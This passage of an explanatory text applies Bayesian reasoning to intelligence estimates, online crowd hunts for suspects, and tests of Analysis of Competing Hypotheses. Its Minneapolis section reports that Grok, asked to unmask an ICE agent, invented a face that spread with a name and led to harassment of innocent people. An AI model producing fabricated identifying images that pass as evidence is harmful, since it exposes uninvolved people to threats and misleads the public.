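| Probability after all these signals | 64% | 32% | 5% |

The walls, the rubbish and the telephone share a row because a wish for secrecy would explain all three. Together they raise the probability of bin Laden only from 30% to 41%, since another terrorist would have taken the same precautions. The walking man raises it more, but how much depends on a guess about how other fugitives live. If another senior terrorist would be as likely as bin Laden never to leave, the final probability drops from 64% to 48%. Two analysts with the same information could easily differ by that much.

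The missing telephone line was evidence that bin Laden lived in the house, but the failure to find weapons in Iraq was not evidence that Iraq had them. A large house usually has a telephone, and a man hiding from American eavesdroppers has a strong reason not to have one, so the missing line was more likely if bin Laden lived there than under some of the other explanations. In Iraq, a search was at least as likely to find nothing if there were no weapons as if they had been hidden successfully. The CIA's failure to identify the walking man was more like the Iraqi case. Bin Laden would have kept out of sight, but the lack of a clear view of the man's face was not a reason to think he was bin Laden.

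The search also avoided one selection effect, because the CIA found the house through the courier before looking at its features. Someone who scanned all of Pakistan for strange houses would have found many with high walls and owners who kept to themselves. Similarly, the Middlebury students checked traffic beside an armored unit they had already located.

### From 40% to 95%

Obama's advisers gave him very different probabilities that bin Laden was in the house. The leader of the CIA team said 95%, most people said about 80%, and the CIA's Michael Morell said 60%. The lowest estimate, variously reported as 30% or 40%, came from a "red team" told to challenge the evidence. Obama complained that the discussion had added confusion rather than certainty, and concluded that the odds were about 50-50.

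Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range like this always implies a single number. They ask the reader to imagine two urns, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%. A person who picks an urn blindly and draws one marble has a 60% chance of red:

½ × 40% + ½ × 80% = 60%

In the same way, someone who finds estimates of 40% and 80% equally believable should act as if the probability were 60%. If the higher estimate is twice as believable, the figure should be 67%. A simple average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%, well above Obama's figure.

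They would also give the red team less weight, because it had orders to be skeptical. Without its 40%, the other three estimates average 78%. But the team leader may have become attached to the theory and been biased in the other direction. Without the highest and lowest estimates, the average is 70%, almost the same as the average of all four. In a 2014 radio interview carried by WUSF, Friedman said that by settling on 50-50, Obama had implicitly given the most weight to the least credible estimates.

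Averaging works only if the advisers share the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe two analysts who both begin with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbor. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, and the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, but an analyst who knew both facts should go higher than 40%. If the two facts are independent, multiplying their likelihood ratios gives about 84%. Averaging was more appropriate in the Abbottabad debate because, according to Morell, the advisers were all looking at the same intelligence and differed because of their past experience.

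The estimates also relied on shared evidence, which leaves some room to defend Obama. If the CIA had misunderstood the courier, every estimate could be too high for the same reason, and averaging would not correct it. Suppose Obama accepted a probability of 70% if the basic analysis was sound, put it at 20% if the analysis was badly flawed, and saw a 40% chance of such a flaw. He would then arrive at 50% (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20%). After Iraq, such a discount was not absurd, but stating it openly would have been more useful because the analysts could have responded. Friedman and Zeckhauser call their way of interpreting the estimates objective, but they accept that the weights depend on judgments about people's credibility.

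Fear of failure is a poor reason to lower the estimated probability that bin Laden was in the house. Kay recalls in *The Point Of Probabilities* that a failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Tehran may have been why President Carter didn't win a second term. That history was a good reason for Obama to demand a high probability before ordering a raid, but it had no bearing on whether bin Laden was there. If an adviser lowers the probability out of caution and the president then demands extra certainty, they count the same fear twice.

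### Would waiting help?

Obama also had to decide whether to act at once or gather more intelligence, at the risk that bin Laden would notice the surveillance and flee. For that, Friedman and Zeckhauser say, he needed to know how far the estimate might move. They call this its responsiveness and would report it separately from the probability. (They returned to the difference between probability and confidence in a later paper, *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2017), which points out that analysts and officials often struggle to define "confidence".)

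They illustrate the idea with hypothetical reports that all begin with a 70% chance that bin Laden is in the house. In one, analysts have exhausted every source, and another month of study is equally likely to leave their estimate at 60%, 70% or 80%. In another, new collection has a 35% chance of confirming that he is there, a 15% chance of ruling him out and a 50% chance of changing nothing. A president might wait a month in the second case but would gain little by waiting in the first. An adviser who says only "70%, with moderate confidence" does not tell the president which case applies.

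In both reports, the possible future estimates average 70%. The Iraq analysts broke the rule that possible future estimates should average to the current one, because they expected inspections to strengthen their case whatever the inspectors found.

### Better reasoning or better luck

Obama ordered the raid, and on 2 May 2011 American commandos found bin Laden in the house and killed him. His presence there is only weak evidence that the team leader had reasoned better than the red team. It was about 2.4 times as probable under the team leader's estimate of 95% as under the red team's estimate of 40% (0.95/0.40). Had he not been there, the result would have favored the red team by a factor of 12 (0.60/0.05).

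A single case also cannot show calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted things turn out true. If a well-calibrated adviser gives 70% on each of a hundred separate questions, the adviser should be right about seventy times, but 70% on a single question is compatible with either answer.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence observed that an analyst can do skillful work and be completely wrong, or careless work and be completely right. Its staff tried to ignore what investigators found in Iraq after the invasion until the staff had finished reviewing the earlier intelligence. By that standard, the Iraq judgment was still poor, and it would have been poor even if American troops had found a large stock of nerve gas. The rocket's dimensions had been available since 1996, the CIA was wrong at the time to refuse to look up the Italian specifications,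 and a count of trucks can't be interpreted without knowing how many pictures were taken.

The Abbottabad judgment was better in several ways that do not depend on its success. The advisers gave numbers, kept other explanations in view and had a team challenge the evidence, and the president heard the disagreement. In the Iraq case, the agencies had argued about the tubes since spring 2001, but the director of central intelligence told the Senate committee that he did not learn of the dissent until September 2002. The committee found that nobody had used the existing procedures for challenging assumptions. (Reformers later promoted such procedures, including Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which compares each item of evidence with several explanations.)

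But these improvements were in how people handled the evidence, which was still thin. A well-reasoned estimate of 70% will be wrong three times in ten, and the president's own estimate was 50%. The comparison is also uneven, because the Iraq inquiries searched thousands of documents for mistakes, while much of what outsiders know about the 2011 meetings comes from journalists' books published after the raid succeeded. If the house had been empty, investigators would probably have asked why the team leader was 95% sure about a man nobody had identified.

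## Crowds searching for a suspect: Boston, the Capitol, Brown University and Minneapolis

After two bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013, users of the discussion site Reddit searched pictures of the crowd for people who looked odd and tried to decide which of them was a bomber. The CIA had worked in the opposite order in Abbottabad, tracing a courier to one house before asking what was odd about it. Volunteers have since searched for suspects after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, a shooting at Brown University in December 2025 and another in Minneapolis in January 2026. Some helped the police, and others brought threats and abuse on innocent people.

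### Who looked suspicious in Boston

A Reddit forum called r/findbostonbombers opened the day after the bombing and drew more than 3,000 users in under half a day, according to Vice's *Reddit Wants the Boston Bomber's Blood*. The police had found the remains of pressure cookers and a dark nylon bag, so hundreds of users combed photographs for people carrying bags. Gawker's *Your Guide To The Boston Marathon Bombing Amateur Internet Crowd-Sleuthing* lists some of the people whom users of Reddit and other sites picked out, and why:

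- One man wore what looked like a blue robe and carried a black backpack with markings vaguely like those in an FBI photograph.
- Another sprinted away from the first explosion in torn clothes, while many people near him crouched or stood stunned.
- A third had a backpack in one picture and seemed to have none in a later one.
- Someone had bought two pressure cookers on eBay.
- Several people had brown skin and backpacks.

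A person who did not expect an explosion is at least as likely to run from it as the bomber is, so the likelihood ratio is 1 or lower. The missing backpack was potentially better evidence, because the bombers left bags behind. But two still pictures cannot show whether a man abandoned his bag, handed it to a friend or turned around. The FBI had evidence of the act itself. Lavoie and Geller (2013) reported in *FBI releases images of 2 men at Boston Marathon* that, according to the agent in charge, one suspect, in a white cap, had set down a backpack at the site of the second explosion.

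One of the forum's moderators compared the search to the picture book *Where's Waldo?*, except that "we don't know what Waldo looks like". He also rejected one user's list of 13 nonwhite men, attributing it to suspicion of Arabs. The New York Post printed a front-page photograph of two teenage runners under the headline "Bag Men", although neither was involved in the attack, according to GBH's *Social Media's Rush To Judgment In The Boston Bombings* (2013).

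### How many innocent people fit

Suppose a bomber has a trait that only one innocent person in 1,000 shares. The trait then has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, far higher than a realistic ratio for a robe or a backpack. The table shows how likely a person with the trait is to be the bomber, depending on how many people the searchers could have picked. All the figures are illustrative.

| Who might be the bomber | Innocent people | Innocent people with the trait | Chance that a person with the trait is the bomber |
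|---|---|---|---|
| People close to the spot where the bomb exploded | 100 | 0.1 on average | 91% |
| Everyone along the race route | 100,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Young men with photographs online | 10 million | 10,000 | 0.01% |

The FBI's evidence placed its suspect in the smallest group, while Reddit users searched the whole crowd, where even a very unusual trait would have matched about 100 innocent people.

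The table also assumes that the bomber is somewhere in the group. Gawker noted that the amateurs relied on a few dozen high-resolution photographs, while the FBI had tens of thousands of pictures. If the amateurs' photographs did not show the bomber, everyone they picked was innocent, however closely the person matched.

### How Sunil Tripathi became a suspect

Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student at Brown University, had been missing since 16 March. On the evening of 18 April the FBI published pictures of two suspects. According to The Daily Dot, officials later told the Washington Post that the FBI had done so partly to protect people whom the media and internet users were wrongly targeting. But the pictures also gave the searchers a face to compare with photos of other people.

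At 7:39 p.m. a former classmate of Tripathi's tweeted that he looked like the second suspect, the man in the white cap. *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes* (Starbird, Maddock and colleagues, 2014) traced what followed in a collection of 10.6 million tweets about the bombing. Reddit users discussed the resemblance in a thread, and some suggested that Tripathi had vanished to prepare the attack. For the next six hours, only one to three tweets a minute linked him to the bombing.

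At about 2:43 a.m., Greg Hughes tweeted that the Boston police had identified the suspects as Mike Mulugeta and Sunil Tripathi. NPR's *The Anatomy Of A Reddit Rumor* (2013) reports that Hughes said he had heard Tripathi's name on a police scanner, but GBH reports no record of the police mentioning it. Within about twenty minutes, the number of false tweets rose from 40 in ten minutes to 4,690. Few people had spread the theory while it rested on a resemblance, and the supposed police confirmation probably persuaded many more. A shootout between the police and the real bombers had also drawn a large audience by then, which may explain part of the increase.

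Business Insider's *The far right is floating conspiracy theories about a CNN reporter* recounts that a local television reporter shared the claim and that Andrew Kaczynski of BuzzFeed then told more than 80,000 followers that "Reddit was right". All the confirmation readers seemed to have, from the police, the television reporter and BuzzFeed, came from the false scanner story. Users who later cited Grok's verdicts on Netanyahu's videos made the same mistake.

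Tripathi's sister received 58 calls from the media between 3:00 and 4:11 a.m. At 5:16 a.m. NBC's Pete Williams said that Tripathi was not a suspect, but speculation on Twitter continued, according to Philadelphia Magazine's *Times Examines How Reddit Smeared Missing Philly Student as Boston Bomber*. Shortly before 7 a.m. the FBI named the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev as the suspects, and the speculation died down within a few hours. Tripathi had died weeks before the bombing, and his body was found on 23 April.

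Starbird and colleagues counted 22,819 tweets that spread the false accusation and 4,485 that corrected it, a ratio of about five to one. They collected only tweets containing words such as "boston" or "bomb", and their collection sometimes failed, so the real totals were higher and the ratio is approximate.

Nothing placed Tripathi in Boston, so the users who named him were searching something like the largest group in the table. Nobody had decided beforehand that the bomber would be a missing person, so his disappearance supported the match less than it seemed to. If Tripathi had been at home, people could have found something else suspicious, such as an angry post or a new pressure cooker.

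His family had also taken down its "find Sunil" Facebook page shortly after 10 p.m. A BuzzFeed reporter tweeted about the removal at 3 a.m., according to a New York Times correction quoted by Poynter (2013). The family removed the page because strangers were filling it with hateful posts, but some users took the removal as a sign of guilt. The accusers had caused the behavior they used as evidence. A family under that kind of attack would be about equally likely to remove the page whether or not its son was a bomber, so the removal had a likelihood ratio near 1.

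The Reddit forum r/findbostonbombers banned unconfirmed personal information, according to an apology by its moderator quoted in Mother Jones' *My Innocent Brother Was Made Into a Bombing Suspect*. New Statesman (2013) found threads there that cleared innocent people and popular posts that warned about false accusations. One Reddit user wrote "Leave the missing guy alone", according to Nextgov's *How Reddit Fueled the Scanner-Happy Media to Out Innocent Boston 'Suspects'* (2013). But the forum's moderators could not enforce its rules on the rest of Reddit, let alone on Twitter or in newsrooms.

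Nextgov also reports that Reddit users circulated a photograph of the man in the white cap that appeared clearer than those the FBI had released. This task suited a crowd better, because anyone could compare the new photograph with the old ones and nobody had to guess a name. Even so, Nhan's *Digilantism* concludes from the users' posts that they gave the police no significant assistance.

### The Sedition Hunters

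On 6 January 2021 more than 2,000 supporters of Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol to stop Congress from confirming Joe Biden's election. Many filmed themselves. The FBI published pictures of people it wanted to identify, and volunteers calling themselves Sedition Hunters began to help.

The volunteers had an easier problem than Reddit's users. In Boston, the crowd had to work out which of many thousands of people had committed a crime that none of the searchers had seen. At the Capitol, cameras had often recorded the crime, and the volunteers then only had to name the person on screen.

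For *Sedition Hunters* (2023), Yu, Venkatagiri and colleagues collected 321,662 English-language tweets that 65,282 users had posted with the community's hashtag over a year. Fewer than 8% were original, and the rest were retweets. The researchers used software to sort the original tweets by topic, and the largest topics included appeals to share a suspect's picture and contact the FBI.

A small group did much of the visible work. In the network of retweets, 63% of accounts were connected to only one other account, and fewer than 2% were connected to more than ten. More than 30,000 accounts retweeted the main account, @SeditionHunters, which never retweeted anyone. Its organizers and a few others gathered pictures, combined them into posters headed "Do you know this person?" and sent them to everyone else.

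The volunteers gave each unknown person a nickname based on appearance, such as #lordlonghair, or used the number the FBI had assigned. This let hundreds of people collect pictures of the same man without naming anyone. They tracked their progress in shared spreadsheets, and one website placed more than 8,000 videos on a map in time order. The posters told readers to send names to the FBI and not to post them on social media. A face-recognition site let users compare people in the footage, but its creator limited it so that it would not link faces to named people.

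Private reporting is necessary even when the people who recognize a face are usually right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million people see a poster and each compares it with 100 acquaintances. If one comparison in ten million produces a mistaken recognition, the FBI will receive about ten wrong names. An agent can rule out ten names by checking where those people were on 6 January. If the names were posted on Twitter instead, strangers could start threatening those people before anyone had checked.

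The volunteers also drew inferences from behavior. Rioters fought the police for about three hours in a tunnel on the Capitol's west side. Because the police were blocking the tunnel, volunteers treated a picture of someone entering or leaving it as evidence that the person had fought them. This is much stronger evidence than carrying a backpack at a marathon, since few people had an innocent reason to go in. But it does not show what the person did inside, and investigators would still need video of them there.

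Yu and colleagues report that numerous arrests and court cases used the community's findings, but they do not give a number. The authorities had made more than 840 arrests by June 2022, but many of those would have happened without the volunteers. The researchers also mention that the community learned from its own mistakes, but they do not count them, so its error rate is unknown. Public tweets can show that organizers asked people to report names privately, but not how many people did or how many of the names were wrong.

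Yu and colleagues warn that the community could not monitor or enforce its rule against naming people, and that relying on a few accounts left it open to disinformation. If someone had fooled the organizers of @SeditionHunters with a forged picture, tens of thousands of accounts might have spread it.

### Mustapha Kharbouch and the missing web pages

On 13 December 2025 a gunman killed two students at Brown University and wounded nine other people. Police detained a man at a hotel, then released him the next day because the evidence pointed elsewhere, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Mass Shooter Manhunt at Brown Resets After Detainee Release* (2025). Police had pictures of a suspect but did not know his name.

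On 15 December an X user posted the name and photograph of Mustapha Kharbouch, a Palestinian student at Brown, beside a police picture of the suspect. *Brown University shooting* (Cercone, 2025) describes how the accusation grew. Some users claimed that Kharbouch's gait matched the suspect's, and others falsely stated that the police had named Kharbouch, much as Hughes had done with Tripathi. Then prominent users noticed that university web pages mentioning Kharbouch had disappeared, and one with nearly four million followers asked why Brown had "scrubbed" its site.

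The pages had in fact been removed. Brown did not say exactly why, but its spokesperson said the university may take such steps to protect people when strangers publish their personal details. Rhode Island's attorney general, Peter Neronha, said there were many reasons to remove a web page, and that police would be looking for the person if the name were relevant to the investigation.

Cercone could not establish when the pages came down. If Brown removed them after the accusation, the accusers had again caused the behavior they found suspicious, and the removal was no better evidence than the Tripathi family's had been. An earlier removal would be harder to explain this way, but it would still be weak evidence of murder, because treating it as a cover-up meant assuming that Brown knew who the killer was and was hiding the name from the police.

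The same thing happened to another young man, who shared a name with someone the police had briefly considered a person of interest. He took down his LinkedIn profile, and several influencers became convinced of his guilt, according to researcher Renée DiResta's *The Rumor Mill and the Propaganda Machine*.

Police questions can also look like confirmation. The commentator Jack Posobiec claimed a source had told him that the Providence police were looking into the student. Kharbouch's lawyers did answer inquiries about where the student was on the day of the shooting. But detectives may have to check a name just because thousands of people are repeating it, so their questions are weak evidence that they have found anything.

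The claim about Kharbouch's gait came with a number, a "97.8% gait match". Like a deepfake detector's score, this figure means little without an error rate. If 2% of innocent people scored as high, a campus of 10,000 would contain about 200 of them. DiResta adds that the method had failed only weeks earlier, when the news site The Blaze used it to accuse a former Capitol Police officer of planting pipe bombs at the time of the Capitol attack. (The Blaze made that error, and the Sedition Hunters did not.)

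### A grey Nissan with Florida plates

The killer was Claudio Neves Valente, a 48-year-old former graduate student at Brown, whom the police also hold responsible for killing a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 15 December. He covered his face with a medical mask, used a hard-to-trace phone and switched the license plates on his rental cars, according to *How the 'Reddit Detective Agency' and surveillance technology helped find the suspect* (O'Brien, 2025).

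On the day users of X first accused Kharbouch, a man the police call John wrote on Reddit's Providence forum that the police should look into "a grey Nissan with Florida plates, possibly a rental". Other users urged him to tell the FBI, and he said he did, according to Fortune (2025). The police learned of the post the next day from an anonymous source.

*A Reddit post helped find MIT and Brown shooting suspect* (Diaz, 2025) summarizes John's account, from a police affidavit, of meeting the suspect. About two hours before the shooting, John saw a masked man in a bathroom of the same building, wearing clothes too thin for the weather. John later saw the man approach the Nissan near the Rhode Island Historical Society, followed him and confronted him. The man asked why John was harassing him.

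Thin clothes and a mask are no better evidence that someone is a murderer than a blue robe is. If John had looked for a student in similar clothes and posted their name, he might have accused an innocent person too. His post was useful because it described a car he had seen the man use, which the police could look for.

According to Ocean State Media's *How a Reddit post unlocked the investigation into the Brown University shooting*, the videos police had published did not show the car. John therefore could not have copied this detail from them. Detectives went back through their surveillance footage and found a grey-blue Nissan. If they had found no such car, they could have discarded his tip.

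Suppose, again with invented figures, that one in a hundred tips about a car is right. Unpublished footage shows the car in the right place for 80% of correct tips and 1% of wrong ones. Finding the car in that footage therefore has a likelihood ratio of 80, which raises the probability that the tip is right from 1% to about 45%. That is easily high enough to justify tracing the car, but too low to accuse the driver.

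Other footage showed a man interacting with the suspect, which seemed to match the Reddit post. The police published the man's picture, and on 17 December John approached officers and agreed to an interview, The Spokesman-Review reported. The footage was independent evidence that the encounter took place.

The car then led the police to records that Neves Valente did not control. Street license plate cameras had photographed it at least 14 times, starting nearly two weeks before the shooting. These cameras cannot search for people on foot, so they were of little use until the police knew which car to look for. The police traced the car to a Massachusetts rental company, which had the suspect on video, and identified him there, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Suspect in Brown shooting found dead, officials announce* (2025). On 18 December they found him dead in a storage unit in New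 Hampshire.

Moderators may have helped by keeping accusations off the forum where John posted. Its chief moderator remembered the Tripathi case and told O'Brien the forum was very sensitive about witch hunts. But one correct post does not show that Reddit users are generally reliable. Gawker predicted in 2013 that if any amateur theory about Boston proved even roughly correct, people would forget the 99% that were wrong. To judge how reliable the forum is, an investigator would need to know how many other cars and people its users reported that week.

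### The face that Grok invented

On 7 January 2026 a masked Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. The Minnesota Star Tribune later reconstructed this and other shootings from bystander videos. X users uploaded a frame from one video and asked Grok to remove the agent's mask. Grok produced a clear picture of a man's face, which spread with the name "Steve Grove". NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) could not establish where the name came from.

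Grok could not see under the mask. It could only invent a mouth and jaw that looked plausible below the visible part of the face. Bayes' rule shows why the invention is worthless for identifying anyone. Let V be what the original frame shows, F the face that Grok generates, and A and B two men who might be the agent. Grok makes F from V and from its general knowledge of faces, so the result does not depend on which man was really under the mask:

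P(F | V, A) / P(F | V, B) = 1

The generated face therefore adds no information to the original frame. This would not hold if Grok had recognized the agent from other pictures, but nobody has shown that it did. Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, found versions in which the man smiled or held his phone differently, so at least some of the visible details were invented too.

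Grok's picture made the search worse because it looked like new evidence. It hid the fact that most of the face was missing from the original frame, and it gave users a sharp portrait to compare with millions of profile pictures, among which they were bound to find men who resembled it.

Steven Grove, a gun shop owner in Springfield, Missouri, did resemble it, but he told Tuquero that he had never been to Minnesota. Angry strangers attacked his Facebook page, and Meta removed his personal account and quickly rejected his appeal. Another Steve Grove, the publisher of the Star Tribune, also became a target, although he shared only a name with the rumored agent.

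The Star Tribune and other news organizations identified the agent as Jonathan Ross. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem and Vice President JD Vance had said publicly that a car had dragged the same agent the previous June. The details Vance gave matched a federal court filing about such an incident, and the filing named Ross.

This identification also relied on a shared trait, but very few ICE agents can have been dragged by a car that month. Officials who knew who the agent was had disclosed the trait while trying to defend him. Their department refused to name him, so they had no apparent reason to point reporters toward Ross. The court had recorded the incident before the shooting, when nobody could have known that it would help identify him.

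### Telling the police or telling everyone

The people who named Tripathi, Kharbouch and Grove had never seen any of them commit a crime, and they published their guesses before anyone had checked them. If each guess had a 1% chance of being right, a hundred guesses sent privately to the police would take detectives some days to check and would produce one suspect on average. Publishing the same guesses online would produce no more suspects and would expose about 99 innocent people to threats.

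Even tips sent privately can waste investigators' time. During the search at Brown, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse worried that nonsense could jam the tip lines, and told online speculators to "just shut up". A tip is usually worth a detective's time if it reports something the sender saw, but usually not if it only notes a stranger's resemblance to a blurred picture.

Publicity could also help. Because John posted where anyone could read it, other users urged him to contact the FBI and someone alerted the police. The killer might also have read the post and abandoned the car. But the post named nobody, so a mistake would have troubled only the drivers of a few similar cars.

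Some researchers think crowds need better guidance. In Communications of the ACM, the crowdsourcing researcher Brabham argues that the Boston searchers made up their own rules as they went. *OSINT Research Studios* (Mukhopadhyay, Venkatagiri and Luther, 2024) tested an alternative in which 30 trained students worked on real investigations for five experts, including journalists and police investigators. The experts praised the speed and quality of the students' work. The study relied on participants' opinions and did not compare the students' error rate with that of an unsupervised crowd, although an expert who assigns the tasks can at least stop a suspect's name from being made public.

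People who accuse strangers online rarely face consequences for their mistakes. The X user who first posted Kharbouch's picture later wrote, "I never said it was you", and wished the student good luck. Tripathi's sister told Mother Jones that Reddit and some individuals had apologized to her family, but that the news organizations whose staff had spread her brother's name had not.

DiResta wants private individuals to be able to sue for defamation more easily. She doubts that audiences will punish false accusers, because influencers can gain followers and political access even when they are wrong. Lawsuits could deter them, but they are slow and expensive, and people can abuse them to silence honest reporting.

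Penalties could also discourage witnesses. John wrote under a pseudonym about a man who had struck him as strange, and he might have kept quiet if an honest mistake could have led to a lawsuit. Any penalty should therefore apply to people who publicly accuse a named person without evidence, and should leave witnesses free to tell the police what they saw.

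## Do structured analytic techniques improve judgment?

The people who accused Sunil Tripathi and Mustapha Kharbouch collected details that fitted their theory and gave little thought to other explanations. Intelligence agencies try to correct the same habit in their analysts with structured analytic techniques, which are written step-by-step procedures meant to make reasoning explicit and less biased. The best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), in which an analyst rates how well each item of evidence fits several hypotheses and prefers the one with the least evidence against it. In most experiments on ACH, people who used it judged no better than people who didn't.

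### Where ACH came from

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, set out the method in his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, trace his interest to the case of Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected to the United States. A series of suspicious events suggested that Moscow had sent Nosenko to spread disinformation, and Heuer concluded that American agencies had not tried hard enough to consider other explanations.

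Such techniques were largely optional until the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken judgment about Iraq's weapons. According to Mandel and Tetlock, the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 then made them mandatory in the United States. American and British government handbooks both teach ACH, and many other countries have adopted similar techniques. Mandel and Tetlock argue that the techniques spread because influential people in the most powerful agencies endorsed them, not because anyone had shown that they worked.

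Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, summarize Heuer's eight steps:

1. List every plausible hypothesis. (More than seven becomes impractical.)
2. List the evidence, including expected things that are missing.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Working across the rows, rate how well each item fits each hypothesis.
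4. Remove items that fit every hypothesis equally well, and reconsider the hypotheses.
5. Draw tentative conclusions, preferring the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.
6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few critical items that might be wrong or have another meaning.
7. Report the conclusion and discuss how likely each of the alternatives is.
8. Name future events that would show that the conclusion is wrong.

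Several of these steps would have helped in earlier cases. In the rumor about Netanyahu, step 2 would have put Iran's failure to claim his death in the same matrix as the envoys' cancelled visit. Step 4 would have removed the routine letters in Kim Jong Un's name, because they were about as likely whether he was well or not. The main problem is the scoring in step 5.

### What the scoring leaves out

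In one common version, analysts rate each item of evidence from −2 (highly inconsistent with the hypothesis) to 2 (highly consistent), then add up only the negative ratings. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example with five items, in which hypothesis A is rated {2, 2, 2, 2, −2} and hypothesis B is rated {0, 0, 1, 0, −1}. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so B ranks higher, even though four of the five items are highly consistent with A and only one is at all consistent with B.

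The ratings have no fixed meaning as probabilities. To see what the rule discards, suppose that ratings of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 mean the evidence had a 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% chance, respectively, of appearing if the hypothesis was true.

| Item | Rating for A | Rating for B | Likelihood ratio, A against B | What ACH counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.8 | Nothing |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.8 | Nothing |
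| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.3 | Nothing |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1.8 | Nothing |
| 5 | −2 | −1 | 0.33 | −2 for A, −1 for B |

If the items are independent, their ratios multiply to about 2.5 in favor of A. ACH picks B because it uses only the last row. Other percentages would change the total, but the first four rows would be irrelevant only if a rating of 2 meant the same as a rating of 0 or 1.

Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that evidence can refute a universal claim but never prove it. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. But analysts usually ask about particular cases, such as whether a country is building a nuclear weapon, and a single contrary report rarely settles the question because the report may be wrong.

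ACH also has no step for base rates. In the example of the island governor, the cancelled speech and the grounded aircraft both fit a stroke and count somewhat against good health. A stroke would score 0 and good health perhaps −2, so ACH would rank a stroke as the likelier explanation. But with a base rate of one true rumor in a hundred, a stroke was at best about as likely as not.

Small differences in how people use the scale can reverse the result as well. Mandel and colleagues describe three analysts who agree that five items count mildly against A and that three items count more strongly against B. All three give A five ratings of −1, for a total of −5. One rates the three items against B at −2 each, for −6, and so prefers A. Another gives two of them −2 and one −1, which produces a tie. The third is reluctant to use −2 at all, gives B a total of −3 and prefers B. (The paper states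 the first and third results the wrong way round.)

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues tested whether these flaws matter in practice with 50 British intelligence analysts, who had on average 14 months' experience. They randomly assigned half to take their scheduled ACH training first and then use ACH on a problem. The other half worked however they liked and took the training afterwards.

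The problem concerned a person from an imaginary region with four tribes, the Acanda, Bango, Conda and Dengo, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts learned 12 facts about the person and how common each was in every tribe. For example, the person was under 40, like 90% of the Conda but 10% of the Acanda. The analysts then estimated the probability that the person belonged to each tribe. Taken alone, the 12 facts fitted the Acanda best, but because only 5% of the population was Acanda, the most probable tribe under Bayes' rule was the Conda, at 46%.

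Answers differed from the correct probabilities by an average of 26 percentage points in the ACH group and 21 in the other group. Random numbers would have been off by 33 on average. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that ACH made analysts less accurate. It also gives no sign that ACH helped, and ACH users were no better at ranking the tribes from most to least probable.

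The analysts' probabilities were also inconsistent. The four tribes covered every possibility, so each analyst's estimates should have totaled 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other group.

ACH did help in one respect. Analysts who used it were much better at judging which facts were useful for telling the tribes apart. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But ACH users who rated the facts well did not give more accurate probabilities than those who rated them badly. Mandel and colleagues tentatively suggest that ACH users concentrate on comparing hypotheses one item of evidence at a time and have only a crude rule for combining the items.

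Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the written work of the same 50 analysts. Those trained in ACH did not follow all its steps, and most of them counted supporting evidence despite the scoring rule. Of the untrained analysts, 80% drew up a similar matrix on their own. The experiment therefore compared ACH, as newly trained analysts actually use it, with a control group that mostly used a matrix too, so it provides little evidence about whether drawing a matrix is better than drawing none.

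### Repeated and uncertain evidence

Investigators often have several items of evidence that come from one source, as when AP's experts on the Al-Ahli explosion all relied on the same misleading clip. ACH gives each item its own row in a matrix that doesn't show which rows share a source. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, included two perfectly correlated facts, so the second added no information. People using ACH tended to count both in full. This tendency grew stronger when the researchers made the overlap more obvious, perhaps because users copied their ratings from one row to the next.

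In the governor's case, the aircraft was grounded because the speech was cancelled. Counting the two as independent evidence would wrongly raise the probability of a stroke from 9% to about 50%.

Karvetski and colleagues also tested a procedure based on Bayes' rule, and it did no better than ACH at improving accuracy or handling correlated evidence. An investigator who writes down likelihood ratios can therefore mishandle correlated evidence just as one who fills in an ACH matrix can.

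In these experiments, participants had exact percentages and could assume they were correct. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) used evidence more like what an investigator receives. In that study, 227 Canadian graduates decided whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each of the six cases included a background check that called one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and claims by two informants rated for reliability on the system NATO uses.

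Such cases have no objectively correct probability, so the researchers tested whether people's conclusions followed from their own assumptions. Before the cases, each participant stated what the verbal terms and the informants' ratings meant as probabilities. Suppose a participant took "likely" to mean 75%, and thought that a weak informant would be right 55% of the time and a strong one 95% of the time. If the background check and the weak informant pointed to a street artist and the strong informant to a gang member, the odds of a street artist were:

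3 × (0.55/0.45) × (0.05/0.95) = 0.19, or a probability of about 16%

In that case, participants' own assumptions implied an average 71% chance of a gang member, but their answers averaged only 58% after the researchers adjusted them to total 100%. Participants were also too cautious in the other cases, whether or not they used ACH.

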